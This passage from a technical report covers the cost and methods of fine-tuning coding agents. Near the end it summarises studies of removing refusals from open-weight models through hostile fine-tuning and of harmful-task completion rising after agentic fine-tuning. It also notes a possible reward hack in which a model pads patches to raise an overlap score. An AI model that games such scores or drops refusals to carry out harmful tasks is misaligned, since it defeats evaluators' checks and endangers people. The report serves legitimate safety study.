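Producing the trajectories can cost far more than training on them. SynthAPI's teacher attempted 458,752 tasks. SERA's rate for running a teacher on rented GPUs was 13 cents per attempt. At that rate, one attempt at each of SynthAPI's tasks would cost about $60,000. This estimate is rough because SynthAPI's trajectories are shorter than SERA's and its teacher was a different model.

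### Two attempts at the same change

SERA's designers wanted coding trajectories without the expense of test environments like OpenSWE's. SERA needs only a project's code in a container and a teacher model, usually the open-weight GLM-4.5-Air. It produces data in four steps:

1. Software picks a function from the project and one of 51 types of bug, and tells the teacher that there is a bug of this type related to the function. Nobody has planted one. The teacher explores the code and changes something, perhaps adding a missing check or tidying a confusing passage. This gives the first patch, P1.
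2. The teacher turns its own trajectory into a written description of the change, using a real example from SWE-bench Verified as a guide to the format.
3. The teacher starts again with only the description and the original code, and tries to make the same change. This gives the second patch, P2.
4. Software compares the two patches line by line.

The comparison measures how much of the first patch reappears in the second:

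r = |P2 ∩ P1| / |P1|

Suppose the first patch to the bicycle shop's code changes eight lines so that `track_shipment` rejects an empty shipment number. The second attempt reproduces six of those lines and adds three others. Then r = 6/8 = 0.75, and the three extra lines don't reduce the score.

Shen and colleagues call a trajectory "soft-verified" if r is between 0 and 1, and "hard-verified" if r equals 1. "Hard-verified" is too strong a term because no tests check the first patch. When r equals 1, two attempts by the same teacher agree, but both could be wrong.

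Dropping the tests makes data plentiful, because pairing each of 1,000 functions in a project with each of 51 bug types gives 51,000 different starting prompts. The team generated more than 200,000 trajectories from 121 Python projects and used some of them for full supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens. Results for the trained models are averages over three runs.

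| Trajectories | Teacher | Tasks solved | Data and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24.4% | None |
| 400 | GLM-4.5-Air | 33.5% | $75 |
| 1,500 | GLM-4.5-Air | 38.9% | $280 |
| 3,000 | GLM-4.5-Air | 39.7% | $560 |
| 7,400 | GLM-4.5-Air | 44.0% | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6% | $2,987 |
| 25,224 | GLM-4.6 | 49.5% | about $4,300 |

The last cost is an estimate based on the paper's rate of 17 cents per trajectory for GLM-4.6 through its developer's paid service. The untrained score matches the one SkyRL-Agent reported with a different scaffold, so the rise from 24.4% to 33.5% may come partly from the change of scaffold.

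### What the headline prices cover

Shen and colleagues say that 40 GPU-days, or about $2,000, are enough to beat earlier models whose weights, data and code are all public. The best of these in their 32,000-token comparison was DeepSWE, which scored 42.2%. The $2,000 does not cover the cost of the model that scored 49.5%, because that amount would buy fewer than 12,000 trajectories from GLM-4.6.

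The SERA paper estimates that matching Devstral-Small-2, a 24B open-weight coding model from the French company Mistral, would cost about $9,000. Elsewhere it gives estimates from $6,000 to $47,000, depending on the teacher model and how it is paid for, and Ai2's release announcement, *Open Coding Agents*, says up to $12,000. These figures are extrapolated beyond the data. The SERA model that scored 49.5% is better evidence of a match, since Devstral-Small-2 scored 50.0%. But the match holds only at a context length of 32,000 tokens, the longest used in SERA's training. At 64,000 tokens, Devstral-Small-2 scored 59.1% and SERA 54.2%.

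The best-known claims are that SERA is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning and 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith, the method that plants bugs in real projects. Both ratios rely on a curve fitted to the runs with GLM-4.5-Air:

y = c − a·x⁻ᵇ

Here y is the percentage of tasks solved, x is the total cost in thousands of dollars, c is the score the curve approaches as spending grows, and a and b set how fast it approaches c. Solving for x gives the predicted cost of any target score.

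SkyRL-Agent's training took 4,601 H100-hours, or $9,202, and reached 39.4%. SERA's cost curve reaches that score at $352, about 1/26 of the cost. The nearest actual SERA runs scored 38.9% for $280 and 39.7% for $560, which suggests SERA was roughly 16 to 33 times cheaper.

A deeper problem with this comparison is that SkyRL-Agent's model learned from its own attempts, whereas SERA copied a teacher that already solved 50.5% of the tasks and that someone else had paid to train. The ratio shows how cheaply one can transfer an existing skill to a smaller model, not that imitation could have produced the skill. Shen and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may be the only way forward once no stronger teacher exists.

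For SWE-smith, the ratio is about 57, which is its cost of $3,395 divided by a predicted $60 for SERA. The cheapest actual SERA run cost $75 and scored slightly above SWE-smith's 32.6%. Using that run lowers the ratio to 45. Most of the cost difference comes from the number of trajectories, about 6,500 for SWE-smith against a predicted 320 for SERA. Each trajectory also cost more for SWE-smith, at 52 cents compared with 19 cents for SERA.

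The two methods used different models, however. SWE-smith's result came from an older student, Qwen2.5-32B, and a closed teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Shen and colleagues gave both methods the same student, teacher and number of trajectories, SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%. Switching SERA's teacher to GLM-4.5-Air, with slightly more data, raised its score to 38.5%, so the teacher made more difference than the method.

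The cost of generating trajectories depends heavily on the teacher model's prices because an agent sends its history back to the model at every step. In a sample of coding trajectories scaled to 32,000 tokens, the agent made 35 calls and wrote 7,700 tokens, but the service read back about 749,000 tokens of earlier text. At the prices in the paper, generating such a trajectory cost 41 cents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, excluding the cost of writing the task, and under 4 cents with GLM-4.5-Air.

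### Specialising in one codebase

A company may want an agent specialized in its own code, which no public model has been trained on. Ai2's researchers tested this kind of specialization on three public projects that supply many of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each project, they trained a student model on 8,000 trajectories generated from that project, at a stated cost of $1,300. The table shows the percentage of each project's benchmark tasks solved.

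| Model | Django | Sympy | Sphinx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, GLM-4.5-Air | 51.2 | 48.9 | 43.5 |
| Student, project data, no filter | 49.9 | 46.7 | 32.3 |
| Student, project data, best filter | 52.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| Student, 10,000 general trajectories | 45.6 | 48.9 | not given |

The filters removed trajectories with very long edits and, for Sphinx, those with very long tool results too. Shen and colleagues chose the best filter for each project using the same tasks as the final score. The student scored lower than its teacher on all three projects without that choice, and also when the context was 64,000 tokens.

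The claim that a small student can beat its teacher is therefore weak, and the researchers have low confidence in it. The Django result supports specialisation, since training on even the unfiltered data beat training on a larger general set by more than four points. For Sympy, the unfiltered data gave no such gain. All three projects are public and probably appeared in the student's pre-training, so specialising on a private codebase could give a larger benefit or expose weaknesses that these tests miss.

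### Whether the code has to be correct

SERA found that checking the trajectories made no clear difference to the students' scores. It trained students on second attempts selected at four levels of agreement with the first patch, from no requirement to full agreement (r = 1). With up to 7,400 trajectories, all four sets gave similar scores, as did trajectories from the first attempt, which have no reference patch to match.

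According to SERA, a student model can learn from a teacher model's failed attempts, because a teacher that writes the wrong patch may still have searched the project sensibly, called every tool correctly and turned an intention into an edit. Using failed attempts also saves money, since less of the teacher's output is thrown away. SERA can use nearly all of it, whereas AgentTuning kept only 5.3% of its candidate trajectories.

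The result shows that agreement between two attempts is not a useful filter at this scale, but the experiment did not compare correct code with incorrect code. A second patch with r = 0 may be a valid fix written differently, while one with r = 1 may repeat a mistake. Shen and colleagues also found that overlap with the real fix closely tracked test results across 1,036 benchmark evaluations. But they found this relation between the average scores of whole evaluations, which doesn't establish that overlap can be used to judge a single patch.

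The statistical test is also inconclusive. It gave p = 0.066 with a large estimated effect, so it may have missed a real difference because there were too few runs. Nothing in the paper suggests that such a difference would favour the stricter filter.

There is good reason to doubt that the finding extends to RL. In supervised fine-tuning, the student copies a competent teacher whether or not the final patch works. In RL, the verdicts determine which attempts become more likely, so wrong verdicts can do harm, as the SWE-Gym audit suggested.

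A model trained with RL could also learn to exploit line overlap. The formula for r ignores extra lines, so adding many plausible lines to a patch can raise r but never lower it. A fixed set of recordings doesn't pose this risk because it can't adapt to the formula.

Dettmers (2026), who co-wrote the SERA paper, recalls in a blog post, however, that a colleague with RL experience told the team that training on incorrect data often works in RL too. He gives no figures, and the SERA paper says that correct code may become essential once a model has learned the basic skills.

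### LoRA or full fine-tuning

SERA changed all of the student's weights. In a common set-up, this full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. That is 144 GB for a 9B model, and processing the trajectory takes further memory. With LoRA, the frozen model takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 18 GB, and only the small adapter needs gradients and running averages.

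*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) likewise attributes the main saving to the optimiser's records. For a 70B model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives requirements of 145 GB of memory and two A100 GPUs for a rank-16 adapter, compared with at least 560 GB and eight or more A100s for full fine-tuning. The 560 GB figure allows only 8 bytes per parameter, so the common set-up would need about twice as much.

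Sources disagree about whether LoRA also saves computation. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing a 2025 study, says it uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, while the *Unified Study* says it adds operations. They can both be right, because LoRA skips some operations and adds others. Full fine-tuning uses six operations per parameter per token, two of which calculate changes to the weights. LoRA can skip those two for frozen weights, which leaves four of six, or 67%, plus a small amount for the adapter. It does not remove the memory that long trajectories need for intermediate results.

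The evidence on quality varies by task. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B. They trained models on three public datasets and tested each model on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. An answer counted as correct only if every tool call was exactly right.

| Qwen3-4B | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
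|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.6 | 28.1 | 45.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.4 | 22.8 | 44.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 88.0 | 30.4 | 47.6 |

Laskar and colleagues conclude that LoRA preserves what the model already knew better than full fine-tuning does. That is plausible, but poor training settings could also explain why full fine-tuning left the model worse than before on two of the three datasets. They report only one learning rate for each method and compare the methods at only one model size.

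*Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) reports that LoRA and full fine-tuning worked about equally well for teaching a model to plan which searches a question needed, but only the LoRA model could still answer ordinary questions about images properly.

For agents that browse websites, however, *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) found LoRA significantly worse than full fine-tuning. Its agents learned long sequences of plans, notes and actions, which may require larger changes to the model than single tool calls do. No study here varies only the length of the task, so this explanation remains a guess.

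LoRA looks safer for RL. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it matches full fine-tuning there even at low ranks, and argues that this is because RL gives the adapter little information to store. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout, so the 10,240 rollouts in each run of the SWE-Gym study provided at most 10,240 bits. A rank-16 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable parameters. However, most of the direct evidence comes from mathematics and other reasoning problems. In *SRPO* (2026), for instance, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full model's score on a mathematics test.

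LoRA also needs its own settings. Thinking Machines Lab advises applying adapters to all weight matrices, because adapting only the attention layers gives worse results. It also recommends a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and says people often forget to change it.

Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA may be enough for single tool calls. Laskar and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. On the dataset used for training, the supervised models were best in 15 of 18 comparisons. On other datasets, GRPO won more often, but its average lead was under one point and it used substantially more compute per example. Earlier studies that favoured reinforcement learning had not compared it with LoRA across such a range of sizes and datasets. These tests score a single response, so the results are weak evidence about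 tasks with many steps.

### Skill and failed runs

Published prices usually cover only the run that worked. SERA's team generated more than 200,000 trajectories, which would cost about $26,000 at 13 cents each. The paper analyzes 78 experimental conditions with three evaluation runs each. Its prices also leave out wages, and one engineer's monthly pay would exceed $2,000.

Dettmers says the team initially trained models in two steps, first to find the relevant code and then to edit it. About 500 examples made an 8B model almost as good as frontier models at finding code. Editing needed many more examples, and generating them took as much computation as generating whole tasks, so the team switched to whole tasks.

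Some problems don't require training. In 2024, Dettmers examined why an 8B model solved almost none of SWE-bench and found that it miscopied function names. Matching each name to the closest real function raised the score to 7%. Making sure every tool call ended with its closing tag raised it to 14%, and further changes brought it to 24%. The main skill was reading trajectories closely enough to spot the cause.

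Preparing the data also takes judgement. About a quarter of the trajectories in one SERA set exceeded the student's limit of 32,000 tokens. Shen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 3,000 trajectories for training. The student scored 40.6% with trajectories that fitted the limit, 37.5% with randomly chosen ones cut to length, and 43.0% with ones that lost only a small part when cut. How a developer truncates long trajectories can matter as much as thousands of extra examples. In another test, removing the teacher's written reasoning reduced the score from 41.0% to 23.0%, which is a reason to choose a teacher whose full reasoning is available.

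A developer also has to know whether a difference in scores is real or due to chance. Scores for the same SERA method typically varied between runs by 1.2 points (one standard deviation). The researchers estimate that establishing a one-point improvement takes about 15 runs, and establishing a two-point improvement takes four.

The agent also has to work outside its training scaffold. SERA learned to use one set of tools, and small differences in the format of their results could make it repeatedly check edits it had already made. Ai2 wrote a program to translate between those tools and the ones in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, but the model still sometimes tried to call a submission tool that Claude Code did not have.

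A little human work can save many queries to the teacher model. Ishmam and Marino had people refine a plan for each browsing task, which took 27 seconds per task in a timed sample. At that pace, refining the 128 training plans would take about an hour, not counting the time to write the tasks and their answers. GPT-5, the teacher, carried out the plans on six versions of the websites and succeeded in 757 of 768 attempts (99%), compared with 60 to 70% in small trials without human refinement. Full fine-tuning on four H200 GPUs then raised Qwen3-4B's score from 20.4% to 37.7%.

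### Three budgets

A hobbyist can start smaller than any SERA run when training a model to make single tool calls. Diehl, in *Fine-tuning With Tool Calling*, gives a short script for training Qwen3-0.6B on custom tools but reports no measured result. Laskar and colleagues raised the same model's score on xLAM from 66.0% to 85.6% with LoRA and about 56,000 public examples, on a machine with eight H200s. RL at this size can also take little money or GPU memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a LoRA run on a 1.5B model that cost about $9, and *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) describes RL with LoRA within 48 GB of GPU memory. Both examples concern reasoning, not tool use.

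RL for coding agents costs more. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final run costs $9,202 for SkyRL-Agent and $18,360 for DeepSWE, not counting the work of building environments and keeping thousands of rollouts running. The RL papers on coding agents that Shen and colleagues cite often have nine or more authors, while SERA's team had one researcher, two engineers and two advisers.

The table uses coding agents because their costs are the best documented. The company example used a different starting model, scaffolds and context lengths, so the scores do not show how much each extra dollar improves performance.

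| | Hobbyist | Small team | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Smallest SERA run | Strongest SERA model | OpenSWE, 32B model |
| Data | 400 trajectories | 25,224 trajectories | About 13,000 selected trajectories |
| Teacher queries | About $50 | About $2,900 | $576,000, including selection |
| Environment building | Existing containers, no tests | Containers for 121 projects, no tests | $891,000 for 45,320 environments with tests |
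| Hardware | About 37 rented GPU-hours | 32 GPUs, later 96, for the whole project | 64 machines for two weeks to build environments, plus GPUs for training |
| Skills | Running published code, renting GPUs, matching the scaffold | Generating data, reading trajectories, training on several GPUs, repeating evaluations | Building containers at scale, checking tests, running large training jobs |
| Failed runs | About $20 to repeat the training on the same data | About $26,000 for all trajectories generated, plus repeated training | No published figure |
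| Cost of the example | $75 | About $4,300 | About $1.47 million before training |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.5%, from 24.4% | 49.5%, from 24.4% | 62.4% with SWE-agent |

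## What fine-tuning adds to models already trained as agents

OpenSWE's 32B model, the most expensive example in the previous section, solves 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives 72.4% for a 7B model as released. The scaffolds and context lengths differ, and the second figure comes from the model's developer. Even so, someone who wants a coding agent may now gain more by downloading a newer model than by training an older one. It is harder to establish how much further training would improve the newer model, because many published fine-tunes start from models released in 2025 or earlier.

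### How developers build agentic skill before release

Developers now begin agent training long before the final fine-tuning, in a stage after pre-training called mid-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on longer and more carefully chosen documents, including whole code repositories and agent trajectories. The table compares the largest K2-Horizon model with the one described in *GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Both models use only some of their parameters for each token.

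| | *GLM-5* | *K2-Horizon* |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (used per token) | 744B (40B) | 375B (23B) |
| Pre-training | 27 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | 1.55 trillion tokens | About 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Longest context in mid-training | 200,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
| RL | Reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use | Five separate specialists, merged into one model |
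| SFT | Before RL | After RL, on 330 billion tokens |

GLM-5's mid-training data includes about 10 million pairs of problem reports and the code changes that addressed them, totaling 160 billion tokens. For RL, its developers built more than 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages, along with thousands of terminal tasks and a set of difficult search questions.

K2-Horizon's developers tested their largest model at successive stages of training on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which gives an agent a live terminal session. The model solved 37.8% of the tasks after mid-training and 70.2% at release, although the RL stage included no tasks of this kind. RL and SFT corrected different faults. After mid-training, 12.9% of attempts contained a loop in which the agent sent interrupt or exit commands for at least five turns in a row. RL changed the form of these loops but not their frequency,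 and they disappeared only during the final SFT. That stage used about 56 times as many tokens as the whole SynthAPI collection contains.

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, measured the separate effect of mid-training. They fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30B model that uses 3B parameters per token, on the same 100 billion tokens of SFT data with and without 500 billion tokens of mid-training first. Mid-training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.7% to 64.5% and on SWE-bench Multilingual from 55.8% to 62.8%. In a smaller trial with 100 billion tokens, most of the benefit came from agent trajectories, which were a small part of the data. The SWE-bench Verified score rose by 3.8 points with them and 0.8 without them.

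The same researchers tested loss masking, on which FireAct's results had been unclear. The model later scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified when they masked tool results from the loss during mid-training, and 27.5% when they also trained it to predict those results.

Training on hundreds of billions of tokens raised scores by one to seven points in a model that also received extensive SFT. An outsider with a few billion tokens should probably not expect to improve such a model broadly, but may be able to improve it on a narrower range of tasks.

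### OpenAI's attempt to push gpt-oss further

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a test of how dangerous an outsider could make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an attacker with RL expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained a nearly finished version of the model with OpenAI's internal RL software. That version had already been through extensive RL, including training with tools, so the study bears directly on what later training can add.

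For biology, the researchers trained the model with RL and let it use a web browser between reasoning steps. The training data combined public and internal biology questions, browsing tasks, and laboratory protocols containing errors for the model to find. The tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, troubleshooting and written questions about biological threats.

Scores rose on many of these tests. The released model had scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored above the human expert baseline. It still fell short of experts on debugging protocols, despite the training data aimed at that weakness. Compared with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, the trained gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological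 risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the model's willingness to answer and its use of a browser. The gain still matters for assessing misuse, because a model that answers and can look things up is more useful than one that refuses. But it is weak evidence that the training taught the model much biology.

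To learn security skills, the agent practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a terminal with common security tools. Each challenge involved finding a hidden string by exploiting a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The agent could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that carried solutions. They then tested the model on harder, professional-level challenges and on five simulated networks where it had to complete a sequence of steps.

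The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any of the security tests.

The biology gain came mainly from greater compliance and browsing, which added little or nothing on the security tasks. The released model had never refused these tasks, so training could not make it more compliant. The trained agent did not try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that advanced the task only 4% of the time. Most of the remaining failures came from weak general agentic skills. The agent misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made tool calls that could not be parsed and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

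The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and having it propose several tool calls at each step and pick the best. Neither method improved the security results by more than four percentage points.

An attacker might be able to achieve more than these results suggest. The security dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not add the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. The comparison with other open models, however, may overstate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. The researchers had not fine-tuned DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 in the same way, so they underestimated those models' worst case.

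The study also dates from August 2025. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 32.1% on MCP-Universe, a set of tasks with real tools, and that the later DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 44.0%. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claimed the best security results of any open model. Poor time management and badly formed calls held gpt-oss back, and agent training before release is meant to correct such faults. Security training might therefore add more to a newer model, or a newer model might need less of it, and a reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about either possibility.

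Later releases need the same kind of test, with scores reported after hostile fine-tuning as well as the released model's refusal rate. Wallace and colleagues add that comparing each release only with its predecessors can hide a gradual rise in risk, because a series of models could reach a dangerous level even though no single one adds much.

### Creating skill or bringing it out

A model that solves a task once in 50 attempts already has some of the required skill, and training may only make it more reliable. Researchers examine this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. (The similar-looking pass^k from the first section requires all k to succeed.) For a single task with success rate p,

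pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If training only makes occasional successes more frequent, pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k hardly changes. A rise in pass@k at large k suggests the model can now solve tasks it could not before.

Singhal and colleagues report both measures for their main mid-training run. The table gives percentages for models trained without and with the run's 500 billion tokens, both after the same SFT.

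| Benchmark | One attempt | Best of several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 → 64.5 | 72.2 → 75.0 (of 3) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 → 62.8 | 72.3 → 77.0 (of 3) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 → 35.5 | 41.5 → 45.4 (of 3) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.6 → 23.6 | 43.8 → 46.1 (of 8) |

The researchers conclude that mid-training increased the range of tasks the model can solve, not just its reliability, but three attempts per task are too few to show this. If training raised the success rate on a task from 20% to 30%, pass@3 would rise from 49% to 66%, even though the model could already solve the task. With 50 attempts, both versions would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Each comparison also rests on a single training run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

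The gpt-oss study looked at much larger numbers of attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

to the model's security scores, where α allows for repeated attempts that fail for the same reason. They estimated that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. By this estimate, the model can occasionally solve many challenges that it usually fails. An attacker searching open-source code offline could afford hundreds of attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

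LoCoDiff provides better evidence that training can add a new skill. In this test, a model reads the history of changes to a file and has to write out its final state. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning reproduced none of the files exactly before mid-training and 26.8% afterwards. In a smaller comparison, the model scored 29.8% after training on 10 billion tokens, half of which showed code changes, and 1.3% after the same amount of training without that data. By the formula in the previous section, a 10-billion-token run needs about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, a little over half of what one pass over SynthAPI takes with a 9B model. An outsider could afford that, but it might not produce a better agent, because Singhal and colleagues found that LoCoDiff scores did not reliably predict performance after SFT.

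The training method also matters, because RL is poorly suited to skills that never appear in the model's own rollouts, whereas SFT can teach steps the student would not have found. This helps explain how SERA's students came close to their teacher. Published gains from SFT still do not show how much the starting model contributed. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on an open dataset of up to 100,000 trajectories, and lists as a limitation that every SFT run began with a Qwen3 model.

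On this evidence, further training most easily brings out skills that were hidden by refusals, a missing tool or unreliability. It can also add a narrow skill if the data teaches that skill directly. Even with good tools and ample expertise, the gpt-oss security runs did not fix the model's general weaknesses as an agent, which is a reason not to expect broader gains.

### What the model loses

Training on agent data can weaken skills the data does not cover. Singhal and colleagues gave Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 100 billion tokens of mid-training at three learning rates, which set the size of each update. They scored the resulting models before SFT.

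| Learning rate | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 79.4 | 79.7 |
| 0.00001 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| 0.00003 | 76.7 | 74.3 |
| 0.00005 | 76.8 | 61.7 |

The loss in mathematics occurred even though a fifth of the mid-training data came from the original pre-training mixture. Mixing in general data, as AgentTuning also did, therefore does not always prevent such losses. Lowering the learning rate prevented most of the loss, but in early runs it also reduced the agent gains after SFT. The researchers chose the highest of the three rates for Lightning and accepted the loss in mathematics. With the lowest rate, the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super stayed within 1.2 points of its starting scores in every group of general tests after 65 billion tokens.

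SFT can also make a model worse at some kinds of agent work. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a single SFT stage made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output, because long outputs dominated the loss, much as household chores did in AgentTuning. Adding a second stage that gave each conversation equal weight restored the lost skill. K2-Horizon's developers found that extensive training on long tasks made their small models prone to repeating themselves, so they added a short final stage based on examples of the models' own loops.

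GLM-5's developers expected each RL stage to erode what earlier stages had taught, so they ended with a stage meant to recover it. The model writes its own responses, and saved versions from earlier stages act as teachers. Each token gets the advantage

A = log(p_teacher / p_model)

which is positive if the teacher would have been more likely to write that token. Training thus moves the model back towards the teacher, but on text that the model itself produces. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model could in principle use the released version as the teacher, since its weights are available. *GLM-5* describes the method only within the developer's own training.

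### Dependence on a scaffold or call format

A fine-tuned agent can lose much of its apparent skill when it moves to a different scaffold. Singhal and colleagues did their main coding tests in OpenHands, then ran the same weights in five other scaffolds: Pi, OpenCode, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved after SFT.

| Model | OpenHands | Average of the other five |
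|---|---|---|
| Super, no mid-training | 71.3 | 54.8 |
| Super, 65 billion tokens | 71.9 | 63.3 |
| Lightning, no mid-training | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Lightning, 100 billion tokens | 63.5 | 59.0 |

Without mid-training, Super solved 71.3% of the tasks in OpenHands but only 48.4% in Codex. Mid-training added 0.6 points in OpenHands and an average of 8.6 points in the other scaffolds, so a test in OpenHands alone would have understated its benefit. The mid-training data included trajectories from more than ten scaffolds, and this variety may explain the improvement. The researchers did not train on trajectories from a single scaffold for comparison, so the additional agent data could also explain it.

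Developers deal with this problem either by training on more scaffolds or by keeping the tools the same throughout. Nemotron 3 Super's SFT data covers a wide range of scaffolds, and K2-Horizon's final SFT targeted scaffold formats that the merged model had not learned. For work with company filings, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) kept the tools identical from data collection through SFT and RL to testing. Keeping the tools identical suits a company that controls its own scaffold, but a model intended for other people's software needs training on more scaffolds.

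The format of a tool call can matter as much as training. With HyperTool, the model writes a short program that calls several tools and passes values between them. The two lookups for the bicycle lamp become one call:

```python
order = find_order(customer_id=4471, item="bicycle lamp")
result = track_shipment(shipment_id=order["shipment_id"])
```

The order record never enters the model's context, so the model has less to read and no shipment number to copy. Du and colleagues compared this format with others on MCP-Universe:

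| Method | Fine-tuned | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| CodeAct, with actions written as code | No | 20.9 | 25.5 |
| ReAct, one call at a time | Yes | 20.9 | 24.2 |
| HyperTool | Yes | 33.3 | 35.3 |

Letting the models write code, with no fine-tuning, worked about as well as fine-tuning them to make one tool call at a time, so part of HyperTool's gain may come from the code format. The fine-tuned 32B model scored slightly above gpt-oss (32.1%) and Kimi-k2.5 (34.2%), two newer models that had agent training but no task-specific fine-tuning. It scored below GLM-5.1 (36.6%) and well below DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

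### Needless calls and invented tools

The clearest cases of fine-tuning causing needless tool calls, such as Luo and colleagues' Llama 3 model, involve models with less agent training than those of 2026. It is unclear whether a similar fine-tune would have the same effect on a model that has already learned when not to call a tool. More agent training can also reduce waste. Before 500 billion tokens of mid-training, Lightning failed 4.1% of its SWE-bench Pro attempts by filling the context window, compared with 0.6% afterward.

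Calling a tool that doesn't exist can be a form of scaffold dependence, as when SERA tried to call a submission tool that Claude Code doesn't have. A benchmark run in the training scaffold can't reveal this fault, because the tool exists there. A developer can check for it by giving the released and fine-tuned versions the same requests in an unfamiliar scaffold, including some that need no tool and some that no available tool can handle.

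## How agent training affects refusals

Almost every trajectory in the datasets described so far shows an agent carrying out a harmless request, so a model trained on thousands of them gets a lot of practice at acting and hardly any at declining. In August 2025, Hahm, Min and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, reported in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that such models complete far more harmful tasks than they did before training. They describe this as a loss of safety, but part of the increase occurred because the models had become better at completing tasks of any kind.

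### The KAIST experiment

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on three open-weight models, once with harmless web-browsing trajectories and once with harmless tasks that an agent solves by writing code. They also fine-tuned two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the coding data.

To measure harm on the web, the researchers built WebDojo, a set of seven mock websites that includes a shop, a forum and a file-sharing site. Its 70 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse, take at most four steps. A program checks whether the agent completed the task and counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a set phrase such as "I can't". The table covers 63 of these tasks, because the researchers used the other seven to develop a remedy. The ordinary tasks come from a separate benchmark, WebArena-Lite. All figures are percentages before and after fine-tuning.

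| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |

For coding, the harmful tasks are 2,085 requests to run dangerous code, such as code that deletes the system file holding user accounts. The ordinary tasks are simulated household chores that the agent performs by writing code.

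| Model | Ordinary coding tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

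### Lost refusals or greater skill

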